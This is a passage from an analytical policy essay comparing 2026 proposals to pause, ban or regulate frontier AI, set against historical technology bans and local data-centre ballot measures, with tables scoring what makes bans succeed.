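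The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits that description. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in the one-page accord the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks seems to treat the companies' promise to act responsibly as a substitute for a law.

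On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump had said that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and nothing suggests that he had the Sanders-Casar bill in mind. But if officials use the new term even for spam filters, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound as if it covers ordinary AI too. Pollsters who use the word will also have to explain it more carefully.

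By September 2026, the dispute had reached the UN Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes a meeting on 23 September at which Amodei and Altman both warned that AI could endanger humanity and asked governments to set safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that such worries were "not a reason to pause its further development". Officials could ignore the idea of a pause in 2023, but Kratsios now thought it worth rejecting in public, even though, by ABC News' account, the two executives had asked only for controls and common standards.

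### What each proposal makes the default

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. The policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

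Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

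| Proposal | What it forbids | What it allows | If nobody decides anything further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Other research, and use of existing models | Training resumes |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Less capable AI | The ban continues |
| Civil society appeal | Frontier AI worldwide | AI below the frontier | The moratorium continues |
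| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence and its "precursors", and for now other advanced AI development | Approved models, once the agency has rules | Both the ban and the pause continue |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Approved releases | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that the government blocks, and growth above any limit it sets | Other models, with evaluators inside companies | Development continues |
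| Amodei's November outline | Early use of a much stronger model for AI research, and anything the government blocks | Training and release after testing | Development continues |
| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government blocks | Other models | Development continues |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Development with voluntary audits | Development continues |

The last column separates proposals that otherwise look alike. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both let a government block a dangerous model. But if its experts could not agree, or the agency had too few staff to examine the model, the company could release it under the FRONTIER Act and not under the MONITOR Act. Experts are likely to disagree, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is safe. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, but no speed limit would apply until an official set one.

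### If China keeps going

The most common objection to a pause is that other countries would ignore it. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the United States would lose some or all of its lead, and the most powerful AI might end up under an authoritarian government with no greater interest in safety. Casar said some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause for this reason, unless an international agreement comes first.

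One reply is to pause first and resume if diplomacy fails. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and pauses for three months of talks. If the talks succeed, both countries slow down. If they fail, the United States resumes with a lead of about six months and a better idea of what China wants. China could prolong the talks while its companies catch up, so the American government would need to set a deadline and be willing to resume development if it passes without a deal. A pause by a single company would have no such bargaining value with China, since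 its American rivals would continue.

Amodei prefers to use part of the United States' lead over China for safety work without pausing AI development. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which would lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz, who favours much stricter rules than Amodei, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States could perhaps manage by slowing down alone. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years. No American lead is that long, so on this view an agreement with China is probably necessary, and foreign competition is a reason to negotiate harder.

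An agreement would also have to be verifiable. Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than software, so most plans rely on counting chips, as *The Closing Window* proposed. But a limit on chips alone would not stop progress. Suppose that developers use four times as much computing power each year and that better methods triple what each unit can achieve, so that AI training becomes 12 times as effective every year. If a treaty froze computing power, training would still become three times as effective each year, and progress that used to take one year would take about two years and three months. To stop progress, a treaty would also have to restrict research, which would be much harder for inspectors to check.

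Neither government seems close to such a treaty. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against forcing them to take sides. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a few days after the accord The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Still, the claim that China would never agree to a slowdown is untested, because the United States has not offered one.

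### Benefits that a pause would delay

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a pause delayed such cures by a year, people they could have saved would die. Many of these people are already ill, unlike the victims of a future disaster.

Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using the systems they have. But the pause would still delay any cures that require models more capable than today's.

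Supporters of a pause can also compare the number of deaths it would cause with the number it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year delay would cause 10 million additional deaths. With roughly 8 billion people in the world, a pause would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by one-eighth of a percentage point. If it lowered that chance by a full percentage point, it would prevent eight times as many deaths as it caused.

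This calculation leaves out future generations and benefits other than longer lives, and many people reject the idea of trading certain deaths against a small probability of extinction. But it does show that the most important disagreement is over whether a pause would make extinction less likely. People who believe it would, even slightly, have a strong reason to accept the delay, while people who value the cures just as highly but think a pause would achieve nothing, or would put a more reckless developer in front, have no reason to accept it.

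### Whether the ban moved the moderate proposals

In late 2026 politicians were discussing stricter rules than they had a year earlier, and some were also discussing a ban. The dates are only weak evidence that the proposed ban made the other proposals stricter. In June Amodei had proposed letting the government block releases, and in July the employees had published their statement. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared more than a week before Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill, though they had announced it earlier that month.

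AI executives had warned about the technology to win support for safeguards, and Sanders used their warnings to argue for a ban. He said that if the industry's own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems.

If the bill made any proposal stricter, it was most likely Amodei's November outline, which came two months later and added the waiting period and a government power to block training inside companies. But Amodei attributes the new steps to the speed of AI progress, which would have given him a reason to go further even without the bill. The White House accord, which came six days after the bill, might have been an attempt to prevent tougher laws. Basu presents it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, which is at least as plausible.

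The agenda-setter model also gives little reason to expect an effect through bargaining, because nothing suggests a majority in Congress would choose the Sanders-Casar bill over the milder ones. A compromise effect remains possible, since Steinhauser could describe his group's position as "more measured" partly because a more extreme proposal now existed. However, the experiments on radical flanks found that an extreme demand did not significantly change support for moderate groups.

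The drafting history of the three December proposals would be better evidence than these dates. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, so researchers could compare its versions to see whether the provisions that changed after 23 September became stricter. They could do the same with unpublished drafts of the other two, and ask the staff who wrote them which alternatives they discussed and whose votes they were trying to win. If a drafter added compulsory approval to attract members who might otherwise have backed the ban, then the ban had an effect, but it cannot explain an approval clause that was already in the draft in August.

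Researchers could also run a version of the experiment suggested for live facial recognition with congressional offices. All the offices would see the three proposals, and a random half would also see a fair summary of the Sanders-Casar bill. If the offices shown the bill favoured the MONITOR Act over the FRONTIER Act more often than the others did, the ban would be making approval before release look moderate, and if they did so less often, it would be causing a backlash.

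## When bans are taken seriously and what evidence moves the debate

Proposals to ban frontier AI are too recent to show what makes a ban succeed. But governments have banned some earlier technologies and declined to ban others, and comparing those decisions with the AI debates suggests what a proposal needs.

### Earlier bans

In October 1995, members of the CCW, the treaty under which autonomous weapons are now discussed, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had used one in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts how the ICRC held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts between 1989 and 1991. The ICRC later warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export the weapons on a large scale. This meant rich countries would lose their advantage within 20 or 30 years at most,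 which helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. There were no victims to photograph, so the ICRC used pictures of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition a few weeks before the conference adopted the ban.

Evidence can influence a debate even when it is unsound. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* argues that the ICRC was wrong to describe blinded people as "virtually unable to work or to function independently".

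Anti-personnel landmines killed or injured more than 20,000 people a year in the mid-1990s, by common estimates. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a ban and tightened the rules on mines instead. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed one in December 1997. Fifteen retired American commanders had publicly supported a ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the 1997 treaty as their model, while *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) draws on the 1996 rules.

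The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was partial at first. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1988, after further evidence that CFCs were causing the loss, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990.

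Human reproductive cloning became a political issue in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the one success in 277 attempts. Many countries banned the cloning of human babies within a few years, citing the danger to the child as well as moral objections. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but a UN treaty failed because governments disagreed over whether to also ban the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

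Britain failed to get a ban on submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. German submarines had killed thousands of civilians in the First World War, including nearly 1,200 on the liner *Lusitania*. But France saw submarines as a cheap defence for weaker navies, and Britain had an obvious interest in abolishing them because its fleet was one of the two strongest. Governments later agreed on rules for using submarines instead, including a duty to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, which both sides broke in the Second World War.

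### Which conditions hold up

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) combines two historical studies into a list of twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. They include another way to achieve the same military goal, a narrow scope, and violations that others can detect. Crootof finds that only one of the twelve, campaigning by civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof was responding to Human Rights Watch, which had argued that the weapons' revolutionary nature makes a ban more urgent. They could both be right, because a ban may be urgently needed even if it is unlikely to succeed.

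The table scores six conditions that also apply outside war. "Substitute" means that people can achieve most of the purpose another way, or that the purpose has little lawful value. "Insiders" are companies, officials or soldiers who made, used or defended the technology and later supported restricting it.

| Case | Result | Separate definition | Identifiable victims | Substitute | Little in use | No veto | Insiders changed sides |
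|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1922 | No ban | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CFCs, 1987–90 | Phased ban | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Landmines, 1997 | Ban among willing states | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human reproductive cloning, national laws | Ban in many countries | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
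| Human cloning, UN treaty | No treaty | Disputed | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police facial recognition, San Francisco | Ban | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live facial recognition, Britain | Allowed under rules | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| Live facial recognition by police, EU | Ban with exceptions | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Emotion recognition at work and school, EU | Ban with exceptions | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
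| Nudification apps, EU | Ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No ban so far | Disputed | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI | No ban so far | Disputed | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Large data centres, Ohio towns | Ban in several | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

Of the conditions, a separate definition has the strongest support, because all nine bans in the table have one. It isn't enough on its own, since submarines were easy to define and attempts to ban them still failed. The condition is also partly circular, because nobody can enact a ban without defining something, and good drafting can create a definition where none seemed possible. The laser treaty, for example, avoids arguments about lasers in general by covering only those "specifically designed" to blind, and it allows lasers that kill.

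Whether a substitute exists also seems important. San Francisco gave up software its police said they were not using, and the EU's exceptions for live facial recognition cover searches that police consider hard to do in other ways. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, similarly found that organisations gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. When courts rejected software that assessed disabled people's care in Arkansas, officials scrambled to find another method. The CFC case shows that a substitute need not be ready at the start. Governments began with a partial limit, which gave companies a reason to develop alternatives, and tightened it later.

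The other conditions have clear counterexamples:

- **Identifiable victims** were missing in six of the nine bans, and submarines had many. Victims do seem to speed things up, as they did with nudification apps.
- **Little existing use** makes a ban cheaper, but CFCs, landmines and nudification apps were all widespread.
- **A venue without a veto** was unnecessary for blinding lasers, which the CCW banned by consensus, and it did not save the UN cloning treaty. A veto matters when some member wants the technology enough to use it, as Russia and the United States do with autonomous weapons.
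- **Insiders who change sides** appear in all three international bans but in few of the others. DuPont had begun to see a market for replacements, so its change of mind may have been a result of having a substitute. Amodei changed his view on slowing frontier AI, but still opposes a pause.

Every case in the table got a serious hearing, including the failures, so the table is better evidence of what gets a ban adopted than of what gets it discussed. Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) observes that a ban on autonomous weapons went from a campaign group's report to a meeting of more than eighty states in little over a year, though it meets almost none of the six conditions. Its supporters had a respected sponsor and a forum in which governments could raise it. In Britain, where ministers chose the options, a ban on live facial recognition met more of the conditions but was missing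 from the consultation. Whether an option gets a serious hearing may therefore depend more on who can put it forward than on the technology.

These conclusions are tentative. Fourteen cases are too few to test six conditions, and someone else might score several of the cases differently. Most of the earlier bans are famous because they succeeded, and few people remember proposals that nobody supported. The cases also influenced one another, as when campaigners copied the landmine treaty. Anyone who already knows the result can find conditions that fit it. A better test would be to list every proposal to ban facial recognition in American cities, including those that died in committee, and have people who don't know the results score them.

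### Which remedy the evidence suggests

Evidence can show that something is wrong without showing that a ban is the right remedy. Suppose employers use software marketed as able to judge from a video whether a job applicant is honest. Different findings about it would support different remedies.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error or bias | The software misjudges women more often than men | Retrain and test it |
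| Impossibility | Faces and voices do not reveal honesty | Stop using it for this purpose |
| Harm when it works | It reads applicants accurately, so they cannot keep their feelings private | Ban it, however accurate it is |
| Incident or insider testimony | An engineer reveals that it wrongly rejected thousands of people | Act sooner |
| Benefit or enforceable safeguards | It reduces fraud, and inspectors can check every rejection | Allow it under conditions |

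**Errors and bias.** Organisations usually respond to errors by trying to repair the system. Johnson and colleagues report that Epic rebuilt its software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with different input data after outside investigators found flaws. But they also found that large audits were highly effective at getting organisations to abandon a system, and that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended sales or use of facial recognition. Error figures can therefore support a moratorium as well as a repair, but they are a weaker basis for a permanent ban because systems can improve, as facial recognition did.

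Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems in the study, but this is not a success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a system as abandoned if even one user gave it up. For example, when some American cities dropped PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, dozens of others still had contracts for it. Most organisations that gave up a system did so by choice, and few explained why in public, so shareholders or costs may have mattered more than the published criticism.

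Better engineering cannot answer the objection that a task is impossible. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses the term "impossible AI" for systems that are said to do something no system can do, such as reading criminality from a face. The EU's ban on emotion recognition shows that this argument can succeed. The Commission's 2021 proposal mainly required companies to tell people when they were using the technology on them. Campaigners replied that such a rule would legitimise a pseudoscience, because people do not all express the same emotion in the same way. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools.

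The EU did not stop police and border guards from using emotion recognition, though it should have if the only reason for the ban was that the technology cannot work. The Act's preamble cites both the weak science and the unequal power between employers and workers, so legislators seem to have needed both arguments. In the United States, the same scientific criticism did not lead to a federal ban. Sharma notes that a federal standards agency described some of this work as "emerging experimental", which suggests that more research might fix its problems.

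*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, the 2022 paper from which Sharma takes the idea, distinguishes conceptually impossible tasks from practically impossible ones. Detecting honesty from a face is conceptually impossible if honesty leaves no trace there, and more data will not help. Predicting an illness is practically impossible if a hospital's records are too fragmented, but better records might make it possible. Practical impossibility is therefore a reason to ban a use until someone shows that it works, while conceptual impossibility supports a ban with no end date.

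Sharma also warns against "criti-hype", which is criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims. For example, a US senator worried that emotion recognition would help governments identify dissidents very accurately. That concern might lead to a ban at protests, but it would also make the software sound reliable enough for employers to buy. Campaigners can argue that a system does not work and that it would still be wrong if it did, but they need to keep the two arguments separate.

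The strongest evidence for a ban is that a system does harm when it works as intended. Tenants in a Brooklyn apartment complex opposed their landlord's plan to control entry with facial recognition. More accurate software would have tracked them better, so improving its accuracy would not have answered their complaint. But this kind of evidence depends on people agreeing that the intended result is harmful. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Indians supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. Someone who sees that as good policing will take evidence that the system works as proof of a benefit.

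Incidents tend to affect how fast a decision is made more than what is decided. Two weeks after an Associated Press story about software that screened reports of child neglect, Oregon decided to drop the software, although the pilot had been running for four years. Fake nudes generated by Grok led to a ban in the EU, while a wrongful arrest in Detroit led to limits on how police may use a facial recognition match. The remedy depended on what the incident revealed and on which proposals were ready.

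The legal route also affects how long a campaign takes. Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns relying on existing law took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 to reach a settlement. New laws banning a type of algorithm took much less time. But the new laws they found restricted only the use of algorithms, so they offer little precedent for a pause on frontier AI, which would restrict development.

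Evidence of benefits is most powerful when the people who would lose them are easy to identify. In 2026, Maine's legislature passed a pause on building large data centres until November 2027. Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) predicted that the governor, Janet Mills, would sign it, but she vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Mills agreed that a moratorium would be appropriate, but objected that the bill had no exception for a data centre planned on the site of a closed paper mill. The mill's closure had cost a town of fewer than 5,000 people hundreds of jobs. That exception might have saved the pause, which gives supporters of a ban another reason to consider a narrower version.

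Safeguards can also weaken the case for a ban if someone can enforce them. The EU lets developers keep selling image generators that have adequate protections against fake nudes, and regulators can test whether a generator still produces them. A company's promise to stop training a dangerous model is harder to rely on if only the company can judge when the model has become dangerous.

### Putting a ban to voters

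Data centres supply AI with computing power, and most voters opposed their development in November 2026, when people outside government could write the options on the ballot. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed data-centre development and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, as quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), while *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (Tom's Hardware) counts 45.

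The data centre measures varied widely in strictness. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five places in Ohio that approved outright bans and four that banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Some Illinois communities backed a moratorium. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, so voters in effect license these projects. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, which would have been much milder than a ban.

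Officials could still try to keep a ban off the ballot. In Trenton, Ohio, residents submitted 336 valid signatures for a data-centre ban, but the city council refused to put it to voters, saying 820 were needed. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court ruled that 128 were needed and ordered a vote. A company building a data centre in the city had joined the case on the council's side. The dispute left a clear record of who had excluded the ban and why, which is unusual for a policy option left out of consideration.

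Petitions can add a ban to the options, but each measure then lets voters choose only yes or no. The people who draft the petition become the setters in Romer and Rosenthal's sense. A resident who would accept a data centre that paid for its own power lines may vote for a ban if the alternative is no new rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban fell sharply when people could choose guardrails instead. The ballot results therefore show that voters preferred restrictions to the existing rules, but not that a ban was their first choice. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) makes voters' preferences harder to see by sorting every measure into "Restrict" or "Allow", so a total ban and a requirement for voters' approval count as the same result.

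The votes are also weak evidence about AI itself. Many opponents worried about electricity bills, water and noise. A company that loses in one town can also build in another, and measures probably reached the ballot mostly in places where opposition was already strong.

A statewide ban was harder to propose because supporters in Ohio needed about 413,000 valid signatures to put a ban on large data centres on the November ballot. The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reports that they did not collect enough. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, though some of them might have voted against the proposed ban because it was permanent. Ohio bases the number of signatures required on turnout in the last election for governor, and Kasler's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot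 issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that record turnout in November has made it harder to qualify for the 2027 ballot.

Support for a ban also spread among candidates. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count in which 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums. One of them, David Crowley of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him. Two days after the election, he was discussing conditions short of a ban: disclosure of water and energy use, proof of local support, and protection from higher bills. The same day, OpenAI published new commitments to local communities and asked lawmakers for rules to "advance responsible investment". If Crowley drops the moratorium once companies accept such conditions, the threat of a ban will probably have helped win them.
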